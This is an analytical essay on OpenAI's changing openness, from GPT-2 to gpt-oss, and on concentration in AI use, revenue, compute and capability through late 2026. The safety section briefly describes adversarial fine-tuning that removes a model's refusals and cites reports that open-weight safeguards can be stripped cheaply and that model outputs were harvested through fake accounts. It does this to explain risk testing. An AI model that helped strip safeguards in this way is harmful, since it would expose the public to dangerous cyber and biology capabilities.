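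On 2 January 2016 an unnamed correspondent sent Musk Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever answered within an hour and mostly agreed with Alexander. He wrote that if a hard takeoff was possible and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

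OpenAI quoted this exchange in 2024 to show that Musk knew the mission did not require it to open-source AGI. The exchange is good evidence of that, but OpenAI cut the quotation just before Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Openness was therefore partly a way to attract researchers, which OpenAI had not mentioned in its announcement three weeks before the exchange.

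The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who was campaigning for open-source AI and against secret, large-scale projects, disagreed with Alexander. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he replied that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. If so, few careless people could use a published design, but an unscrupulous person with the hardware still could, which was Sutskever's worry.

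*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that, even without a hard takeoff, OpenAI's published results made it easier to create close competitors to DeepMind, some of which might care less about safety. The founders wanted DeepMind to have competitors, so they and their critics expected the same effect but disagreed about whether it was good. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, found that people working on AI safety were divided on the question, and suggested asking which parts of AI research should be open instead of treating openness as a single choice.

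### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI shared a lot in its first years. In 2016 it released Gym, a free set of environments for training and comparing systems that learn by trial and error. Its researchers published their papers and much of their code, and in 2018 it released the weights of the first GPT model. But in its charter that year, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

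In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-2 but released only a small version of the model, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers at Brown University had built their own copy from the published method, using about $50,000 of cloud computing.

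OpenAI also published the method behind GPT-3 in May 2020, but it has never released the weights. From June it sold access through its API instead. It gave three main reasons: the revenue would pay for research, most people could not run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the service. Only Microsoft got more than API access, through an exclusive licence. Meta built a model of about the same size from the published research and shared it with researchers in 2022, but by then only a company with a great deal of compute could copy OpenAI's models.

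When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it stopped publishing the method too. The technical report contained test results and a discussion of risks but left out the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected that to change. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, argued that withholding such details held back science more broadly (Sawers, 2025).

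In a 2016 email, Sutskever had anticipated secrecy, but only to keep dangerous technology from unscrupulous people. The nonprofit was not supposed to have competitive reasons for secrecy. By 2023, however, OpenAI had promised investors a return, and its research was the most valuable thing it could offer them.

### The return to open weights in 2025

OpenAI continued to publish some models outside its main business, including CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone may use, change and sell them under the Apache 2.0 licence.

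The two gpt-oss models were good but not OpenAI's best. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss 登場* (2025), the Chinese version of its announcement, the larger one nearly matched o4-mini, one of the smaller models OpenAI was selling, and ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needed only 16 gigabytes, which many personal computers have. Two days after releasing them, OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it kept private. It also kept the gpt-oss training data private, and the European Open Source AI Index notes that the licence covers only the weights. Withholding training data is normal for the industry, since Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data.

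In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted AI to be "available to the many and not concentrated in the hands of the few". Altman had used almost the same words in his draft of the launch announcement in December 2015, but the founders dropped them. By 2025, OpenAI also wanted other countries to build on "US-led rails", and hoped open weights would persuade undecided governments to choose "democratic AI" over "autocratic AI".

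Competition from China had made this more urgent. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open model in January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about openness. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) pointed out that OpenAI was still keeping its most valuable technology to itself.

Google was still part of OpenAI's argument. In *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025), a newsletter from the same day, OpenAI accused Google of using its search monopoly to stifle competition in AI. It wanted large platforms either to share data from their older products or to stop training their own AI on it. OpenAI's complaint about Google's control of phones and browsers was reasonable, but it was asking Google to share its main advantage more openly than OpenAI shared its own.

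OpenAI said that feedback on gpt-oss would help it decide whether to keep investing in open models. Its later open releases have been narrow:

- In October 2025 it adapted the two gpt-oss models to check text against a developer's safety rules (OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025)).
- In March 2026 it published ready-made rules for protecting teenagers, for use with those models (OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026)).
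- In April 2026 it released a small model that finds and removes personal data, such as names and bank account numbers (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026)).

These are useful tools, but none of them gives outsiders a stronger general model than they had in August 2025. All nine releases that OpenAI listed between July and early November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, were products or services that it runs itself. One of them gave 100,000 academic researchers free use of its most advanced models, whereas in 2016 OpenAI had shared its methods with researchers.

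### What each kind of sharing gives away

OpenAI has shared its work by publishing methods, publishing weights, selling access and giving free use. They differ in how much power they transfer.

| Kind of sharing | What others can do | What OpenAI keeps | Can OpenAI take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing methods | Build a similar model, if they have the compute and data | The trained model | No |
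| Publishing weights | Run, change and pass on the model without OpenAI's permission | The training data, usually, and any better models | No |
| Selling access | Use the model and build products on it | The weights, the prices and the rules of use | Yes |
| Giving free use | Use the model within limits that OpenAI sets | The same, and the choice of who gets how much | Yes |

OpenAI has moved down this table as its models have improved, but it argues that access to them still spreads power. In its 2024 reply to Musk, it said that a charity, Digital Green, had used its models to make farming advice in Kenya and India 100 times cheaper, and that Albania was using them to speed up its entry into the European Union. These are OpenAI's own examples, but the basic claim is convincing. A farmer who gets good advice, or a person who can start a business without hiring a lawyer and a programmer, can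 do things that only richer people could do before. Most of these people could not use the models' weights if OpenAI released them.

In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company's long-term aim was to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, and that societies are safer when many people share power. *OpenAI官宣IPO后，Altman发文阐述“三大目标”* (赵) notes that they did not explain how OpenAI would balance this aim against its commercial interests. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in August Altman warned that a few companies or people might end up controlling AI. OpenAI's frontier models were still entirely closed.

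The weakness in this argument is that OpenAI can withdraw the models it provides, as it did in February 2026 with GPT-4o, which some users had become attached to. A user on its developer forum asked it to publish the weights so that people could keep running the model themselves (*Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*). Losing a favourite chatbot is a small harm, but businesses and governments that rely on OpenAI could also lose access to its models. GPT-2 is still available to anyone because OpenAI published its weights, so OpenAI can't withdraw it in the same way.

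Competition reduces this problem because customers who can switch to Google or Anthropic are much less exposed. Access therefore spreads power more when several developers offer similar models, and would spread it much less if OpenAI were the only company with AGI.

Altman told US senators that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from the chips to applications such as ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI*. That would spread the use of AI widely while leaving control of it in one country.

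Open weights also have limits, because publishing them gives the most power to people who already have machines and engineers. Mozilla surveyed developers with the research firm SlashData and found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach finished products. The most common complaint, mentioned by 27%, was the cost of computing.

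### The safety case for keeping weights closed

A developer that hosts a model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and correct faults. It loses all of these controls once the weights are public, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing.

OpenAI tested for this risk before releasing gpt-oss. Its staff acted as attackers would, retraining the larger model on specialised biology and cybersecurity data and removing its refusals. Even though they used OpenAI's own training tools, the altered versions did not reach the level that the company classes as "High" risk. Three groups of outside experts reviewed the method. The test was sensible because it measured what a determined person could do with the model rather than how it behaved at release.

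OpenAI's best models would now fail such a test. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, classifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity abilities. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI published the weights, every criminal group with enough hardware would have those abilities, and software makers would have no time to prepare. That would undermine the founders' hope that many similar systems could keep any one bad actor in check.

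The danger became less theoretical in 2026. The chairmen of two US House committees investigated Chinese open-weight models and published their findings in November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that an American developer tested the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu and found it about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee says anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. It also cites public reports that an attacker broke into several South Korean banks using a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

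These cases support keeping the most dangerous models closed, but they also suggest that doing so only delays the spread of similar abilities. If others publish models with those abilities within five months, secrecy gives defenders up to five months to fix their software. That time is worth having, especially if OpenAI uses it to help them.

Safety also explains less of OpenAI's secrecy about its older models. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss, a text model whose weights it has released, outperformed GPT-4o on some tasks. GPT-4o also handles images and speech, which brings other risks, such as imitating voices. But GPT-3 handles only text and has been far behind freely available models for years. If danger were the only reason for withholding weights, OpenAI could release its old models once they no longer added to the risk, but it has not adopted such a policy.

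### Chinese companies as the main source of open models

Wheatley reports that virtually all the major Chinese AI developers publish their models' weights. Anthropic had not published any by August 2026. He writes that the Chinese models have matched the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Mozilla's figures suggest a small gap. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-ranked models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about four months on average.

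OpenRouter is a service that lets developers switch between models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models used most there in August had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they chose a service for comparing models and prices, and the figures leave out direct use of ChatGPT.

The House investigation gives a better picture of ordinary companies. Airbnb told the committees that it runs adapted versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on US servers. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000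 to run. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers. The third example was Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) writes that companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The committees also found that no American open model matched the Chinese models on price and performance. OpenAI had published gpt-oss partly to fill that gap, but by November 2026 it was 15 months old and OpenAI had not released a successor.

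The chairmen, both Republicans, consider this dependence a security risk and want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. They compare the models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American telephone networks had to replace at a cost of billions. The comparison is only partly right, because a model that runs on Airbnb's American servers does not have to send any data to China, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces one risk. The model may still have hidden weaknesses that ordinary tests miss, and it can be hard to remove. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model it had built into a larger system could take six months.

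OpenAI and other American companies may have contributed to these models unwillingly. The House committee says federal investigators found Chinese developers using fake accounts to collect the outputs of leading American models and copy their abilities. If so, selling access to a model can spread the technology even when its owner publishes neither the weights nor the method, because competitors can learn from the outputs.

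It is uncertain how long the Chinese companies will keep giving their models away. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the House committee says the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. If the releases stopped, Airbnb could keep the Qwen models it has already downloaded, but it would have to get better ones from another company or rent them as a service, which is how OpenAI supplies its best models now.

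## OpenAI's share of AI use, revenue and capability, 2022–2026

OpenAI's power over its customers depends partly on how many could switch to an equally good product. ChatGPT still has by far the largest audience of any chatbot, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business spending during 2025 and in total revenue in 2026. In November 2026, the two companies' best models were about equally capable.

### Consumer use

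OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 100 million weekly users a year later, 200 million in August 2024 and 400 million in February 2025. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* puts the number at more than 700 million at the end of July 2025, when users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. By February 2026, OpenAI reported 900 million, according to The American Bazaar.

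OpenAI's competitors grew faster. The research company Sensor Tower estimates how many people use each AI assistant on the web or a phone. Its *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) found that ChatGPT's share of users fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. By the end of May it was 46.4%, with Google's Gemini at 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude at 10.3% (Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026)). ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million.

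The ratio between the two largest services was similar in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. In that survey, 44% said they used ChatGPT, up from 18% in 2023, and 24% said they used Gemini (*U.S. chatbot use passes 50 percent*). Only about half of the adults used any chatbot, which means many must use both. This matters for OpenAI's power because people who already use a second chatbot can easily switch.

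Other estimates make ChatGPT look much more dominant. Similarweb counts visits to chatbots' websites. Statcounter, whose results appear in Belfiore's *Chatbots IA, le baromètre de septembre* (2026), counts the visits that chatbots send to other websites. The marketing company Graphite uses Similarweb's data to count sessions on both the websites and apps of six chatbots, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

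| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, web and app (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website visits (Similarweb) | May 2026 | 53% | 27–28% | 9% |
| Visits sent to other websites (Statcounter) | September 2026 | 80.5% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| Web and app sessions, six chatbots (Graphite) | September 2026 | 81% | under 10% | under 10% |

Most of the difference between users and sessions probably comes from how often people return. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month counts as one user of each, but nearly all of that person's sessions are on ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* found that ChatGPT's users spent about 17 minutes a day in its app in November 2025, compared with 11 minutes for Gemini's.

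Website visits make up roughly an eighth of this activity. Similarweb counted an average of 9.5 billion visits a month to AI websites in the year to May 2026, whereas Graphite counted 76 billion web and app sessions in September. Website counts leave out apps, where ChatGPT is strongest. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, from the OECD's AI team, has the same limitation because it counts visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites.

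Statcounter's figure is the weakest evidence of how much people use ChatGPT, because it also depends on how a chatbot displays links. In May 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's footnote-style citations with clickable company names. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) found that visits from ChatGPT to companies' homepages then rose sharply and stayed high. A change like this can raise ChatGPT's share of outgoing visits even if nobody uses it more.

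All four measures also leave out much of the audience for Google's AI. Google puts AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of many search results. Similarweb found them on at least 43% of American searches. People who read these answers are using Google's AI without opening Gemini.

The decline in ChatGPT's share is clearer than its exact level. Its share of website visits fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9% to more than a quarter. ChatGPT did not lose visits over that period. Its share fell because the market grew. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* attributes Gemini's rise mainly to Google's promotion of it on Android phones. OpenAI has no phone operating system on which to promote ChatGPT.

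The decline may have stopped. Graphite found that ChatGPT's sessions were roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026 but began rising again in July. Without user estimates for the autumn, it is unclear whether OpenAI has won back any of the share it lost.

### Business spending and revenue

OpenAI had lost its lead among business customers by 2025. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that OpenAI received 50% of what companies spent on language models in 2023, but only 27% in 2025. Anthropic's share rose from 12% to 40%, and Google's from 7% to 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it had a reason to present the figures in Anthropic's favour, but Anthropic's later revenue growth makes them believable.

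There is less evidence on business spending in 2026. On 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's enterprise sales had more than doubled since July and that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put that revenue at $50 billion. The correction makes the earlier report less reliable, but it does not rule out rapid growth in enterprise sales.

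Total revenue allows a comparison over a longer period. The table uses run rates, which project a recent period's revenue over a full year. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published the company's figures for 2023 to 2025, and Anthropic's chief executive has given similar figures for his company. Most of the 2026 figures come from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

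| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | 95% |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion | 86% |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | $9 billion | about 69% |
| July–August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion | about 38% |
| November 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion | 38% |

Anthropic's revenue run rate probably overtook OpenAI's in the spring of 2026. It more than tripled in the first quarter, to over $27 billion by the end of March. OpenAI's was about $28 billion at the end of March if it grew steadily between December and August.

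OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing for a time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's run rate did not change in October or November, and that its results for the quarter were nearly 20% below its own projections. Anthropic warned in its public offering filing that its growth might slow sharply.

These figures are imperfect because a single good month can inflate a run rate, and companies may count sales through cloud partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model on Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $20, one developer might record $100 in revenue and another $80. But accounting differences alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because Anthropic's figure would have to be more than 60% too high for the two companies to be level.

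Anthropic could overtake OpenAI with far fewer users because it earns more from each of them. Dividing the November run rates by the monthly users in May gives about $45 a year per user for OpenAI and $330 for Anthropic. The comparison is crude because much of the revenue comes from companies that use the models through an API, but it shows how little most ChatGPT users pay. OpenAI has begun to earn money from free users through ads, which Similarweb found in about 26% of ChatGPT's responses.

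Google has no comparable figure because it earns money from its models through search advertising, cloud contracts and subscriptions, and it would earn some of that money without them. Its parent company, Alphabet, had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025, eight times OpenAI's current run rate. Google can therefore pay for research out of its profits, while OpenAI has to keep raising money from investors.

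### Compute

Friar reported that OpenAI's compute capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Sutskever's 600 GPUs in 2017 would have drawn about 0.0002 gigawatts.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI has more computing than its competitors, because they do not publish comparable figures for the machines they have running. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, instead compares long-term commitments to buy computing, and puts Anthropic's at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Either company might renegotiate these commitments or fail to pay. At current run rates, OpenAI's commitments equal 15 years of revenue and Anthropic's equal 11.

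Google's position is probably stronger than either. It designs its own AI chips and owns its data centres. In February 2026 Alphabet said it expected to spend $175–185 billion on capital investments that year, mostly on servers, data centres and networks. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing. The amounts are not directly comparable, because Google's equipment will last for years and also serves search, YouTube and cloud customers, including Anthropic. But Google can decide how much of its own capacity to give its researchers, whereas OpenAI has to rent most of what it uses.

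OpenAI has narrowed the enormous compute gap with Google that worried Sutskever in 2017, but there is no evidence that it has ever had more total compute than Google. For a few years, though, it may have used more compute on its best model than Google did.

### Capability

OpenAI had its clearest lead in capability in 2023. It released GPT-4 that March, and no competitor clearly matched it for about a year. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers from unnamed models. Since then the top position has changed hands several times. Google took it with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, for example, and with Gemini 3 Pro that November.

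The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap equalled about four months of progress. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days later, and by 17 November Epoch had found that the new model roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

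Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also found GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 close. It ranked Astra second overall to Fable but found it strong in science. With a gap this small, the order depends partly on which tests an index includes and how it weights them. A company that needs a model for chemistry could reasonably choose a different one from a company that needs a model for programming.

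Parekh calls the frontier "a two-horse race", which fits the November scores. Google is still a contender, though, because it held first place a year earlier and has more money and compute of its own than either of the two leaders. Several other developers also seem to be close, since Mozilla estimates that the best open models are about four months behind. OpenAI is one of a small group at the frontier and no longer has the kind of lead it had with GPT-4.

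### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To calculate it, they square each company's percentage share and add the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Suppose four companies have shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Adding the squares of these shares gives an index of 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100, or 4,200. If each company had 25%, the index would be 4 × 625, or 2,500. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so the leader in the first example accounts for 3,600 of the 4,200 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index, which is about 2.4 in the first example.

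When US competition authorities review mergers, they treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. A market split equally among fewer than six companies exceeds that threshold.

Sensor Tower's estimates are probably the best basis for the consumer chatbot index, since they cover both web and app users. ChatGPT contributes 46.4², or 2,153 points, Gemini 767 and Claude 106, for a total of 3,026. The remaining 15.6% of the market adds almost nothing if it consists of many tiny services, and 243 points if one company has all of it. The index is therefore between about 3,030 and 3,270, roughly the same as in a market split equally among three companies.

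The same calculation for the other measures gives very different results.

| Market | Date | OpenAI's share | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | May 2026 | 46.4% | 3,030–3,270 |
| Chatbot website visits | June 2025 | 76% | 5,800 |
| Chatbot website visits | May 2026 | 53% | 3,650 |
| Chatbot sessions | September 2026 | 81% | 6,630–6,740 |
| Business spending on models | 2023 | 50% | 2,700 |
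| Business spending on models | 2025 | 27% | 2,800 |

The figures for website visits and business spending leave out smaller companies, so the true values are somewhat higher. The values for all of these markets are well above 1,800, and measured by sessions, the consumer market has the equivalent of only one and a half equal-sized companies.

The HHI for business spending barely changed between 2023 and 2025, although OpenAI lost almost half its share and Anthropic became the leader. The index measures how unequal the shares are, but not who holds them or how easily a competitor can take them. A market whose leader changes within two years is less of a threat than one with the same HHI and a leader nobody can catch.

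### From models to chips

In *Artificial Intelligence*, however, economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026) calculated the HHI at each stage of the industry, from AI models to the minerals in chips, and found that models were the least concentrated.

| Stage | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 |
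| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to AI chips | about 57% (largest supplier) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

The figure for AI models is based on the shares of about a dozen providers on OpenRouter, the model-switching service, on 20 July 2026. Like Mozilla's figures from the same service, it excludes people who use ChatGPT directly. It also excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, and all American developers together accounted for 33%.

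Akimitsu concludes that the market for models is not highly concentrated, but he relies on data from OpenRouter, which he acknowledges is only a proxy for the wider market. Using Sensor Tower's user data instead raises the concentration index from about 1,150 to more than 3,000, which reverses his conclusion. His result reasonably describes independent developers who shop around for models, but not the public.

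He also gives an index of about 490 for 2025, based on how many frontier models each organisation released. About 20 developers with equal shares would produce the same index. But each release counts the same however many people use the model, and an organisation can raise its share by releasing several similar models. The index shows that many organisations can build advanced models, which is encouraging for competition, but it doesn't show how many can match the best.

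When Akimitsu groups the same models by their developers' country, the index rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones released 68. The 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models released by July. Still, it shows how an industry with many developers can leave most governments dependent on two countries.

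The chip results don't rely on OpenRouter and are more worrying for anyone hoping competition will spread control of AI. Akimitsu reports that one company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. He doesn't calculate an index for accelerators, but that share alone would contribute almost 7,400 points to one. Even if OpenAI moves work from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's or Oracle's, it still depends on chips that TSMC packages and machines that only ASML makes.

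*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) similarly argues that several models across the industry may rely on the same cloud company, chip supplier or distribution platform, so a wide choice of products can hide concentrated power. On this view, counting model developers overstates their independence. The objection applies most strongly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which share several suppliers and investors, and less to Google, which has its own chips and cloud but still needs outside manufacturers.

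### How the choice of market changes the answer

The *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found in January 2025 that the market for general-purpose AI was highly concentrated. It warned that if hospitals, banks and other important organisations all relied on the same few models, a flaw in one model could cause failures in many places at once.

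This finding and Akimitsu's 1,150 concern different markets and dates, so they need not conflict. ChatGPT had more than three quarters of chatbot website visits in early 2025 and has since lost a lot of that share. The risk of a shared flaw depends on how much people and companies rely on each model, and by those measures the market was still highly concentrated in 2026.

If people see chatbots and search engines as alternatives, OpenAI's share of the market is much smaller. In an earlier edition of its study, Graphite found that Americans used AI chatbots about 34% as much as search engines, which would give chatbots about a quarter of the combined market. With 81% of chatbot sessions, ChatGPT would then have about a fifth of the total, and Google would have most of the rest.

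Which definition fits depends on the task. Economists usually define a market by asking what customers would switch to if a product became worse or more expensive. Someone looking up a train time can use ChatGPT or Google Search, but a programmer who needs a model to rewrite a large system can choose among only a few of the best ones. OpenAI may therefore face strong competition for simple questions and much less for difficult work, or the reverse if its rivals have better models.

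### Why scale favours a few companies

Competition among several developers might not last. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that the market for foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude) tends towards a few companies. They accept that the leaders compete fiercely, but expect the large fixed costs of compute, data and skilled staff to favour the biggest developers over time.

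Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year training equally good models, and answering a request costs each of them one cent. The larger one handles a trillion requests a year, roughly ChatGPT's rate in mid-2025, and the smaller one handles 100 billion.

| | Larger developer | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost per request | 1 cent | 10 cents |
| Cost of answering a request | 1 cent | 1 cent |
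| Total cost per request | 2 cents | 11 cents |
| Annual result at a price of 3 cents | $10 billion profit | $8 billion loss |

The larger developer can use its profit to train a better model the following year, which may attract more customers and widen the gap. Korinek and Vipra use the term "market tipping" for the danger that one company eventually takes nearly the whole market. They also describe economies of scope: a developer can use the same model for many products, such as a chatbot, a coding tool and a customer service agent, and so pays for most of the training only once.

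Their other concern is vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. Google, for example, has chips, data centres, models, a search engine and a phone operating system. It can save money by combining them and can promote Gemini where OpenAI would have to pay or ask permission.

Anthropic's rise is the best evidence against a simple version of the argument. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had about 20 times Anthropic's revenue and a far larger audience, yet Anthropic overtook it in less than three years. The smaller developer in the example could survive by charging more than 11 cents for work that customers value highly, and Anthropic similarly concentrated on programmers and businesses. Its investors were also willing to cover its losses while it grew.

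Anthropic still had to become enormous to succeed, with $895 billion in compute commitments, and very few new companies could raise that much. The evidence fits a market in which a handful of developers can overtake one another but few others can join them. Cheap open models limit what the leaders can charge for older abilities, but have much less effect on prices for abilities that only the latest models have.

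### Market share and control of AGI

An 81% share of chatbot sessions would not by itself bring OpenAI close to the kind of control its founders feared, because AGI requires more than users, and a chatbot's users don't have to contribute anything to the next model. Anthropic matched OpenAI in capability with a much smaller audience. DeepMind had no popular chatbot when OpenAI's founders considered it the greatest danger.

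Market share still has some influence on who builds AGI. Revenue pays for compute, customers show a developer where its models fail, and a government may hesitate to restrict a service that much of the population uses every day. A company with an established audience could also distribute AGI faster than its competitors. These advantages give OpenAI power that capability scores don't measure, although Google has most of them too.

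If progress speeds up as suddenly as the founders feared, a developer's technical lead will matter more than its share of sales, and even a four-month lead might be enough. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a measurable lead that long on the November scores.

Those scores cover only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI and Anthropic both have more advanced models that they have not released, and Altman expected to call an internal system AGI by the end of 2026. A developer could therefore have AGI for some time before it affected user numbers, revenue or public test results.

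## Whether control would be more concentrated if OpenAI had not existed

In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had models at or near the frontier, and several Chinese companies were a few months behind. The field was much less concentrated than OpenAI's founders had feared in 2015, when they thought Google alone might own AGI. But other companies might have caught up with Google anyway, so judging OpenAI's effect requires a comparison with a world in which it never existed.

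If the founders had failed to agree in December 2015 and had gone back to their other jobs, the people and motives that produced OpenAI would still have existed. Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google. Musk would still have been rich and afraid of Google, and he might have funded a different laboratory. Google's researchers would still have published the transformer in 2017.

The answer also depends on when Google's competitors would have appeared. Suppose Google on its own would have built AGI in 2032. If a strong competitor would have appeared by 2030 without OpenAI, the founders' worry was unfounded. If the first competitor would have appeared in 2034, Google would have had AGI to itself for two years, and OpenAI prevented that. But OpenAI may also have changed when AGI arrives. If competition makes Google build it in 2028 instead of 2032, everyone else has four fewer years to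 catch up.

### If Google had stayed far ahead

Google had most of what it needed to stay ahead. Eight researchers there wrote the transformer paper, and by 2021 the company had built LaMDA, a conversational language model. In 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google had far more GPUs than anyone else. Microsoft was one of the few companies that could have paid for a rival, but in 2019 it judged itself years behind, and it caught up by investing in OpenAI.

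*Book review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, describes Hassabis's wish to bring the best AI developers together in one team. Under this plan, which believers called the "singleton" plan, one laboratory would build AGI on behalf of humanity and release it only after making sure it was safe. Rosa Del Mar (2026), a website that summarises podcasts, reports Mallaby's view that the plan became implausible once OpenAI existed. If Mallaby is right, OpenAI did what its founders intended before it had built anything important.

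Google's finances also suggest that it could have kept a lead for a long time. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) shows a net profit of $132 billion for 2025, slightly more than the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at their November 2026 rates. Google recovered quickly even after falling behind. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model prompted a "code red" at OpenAI at the end of 2025.

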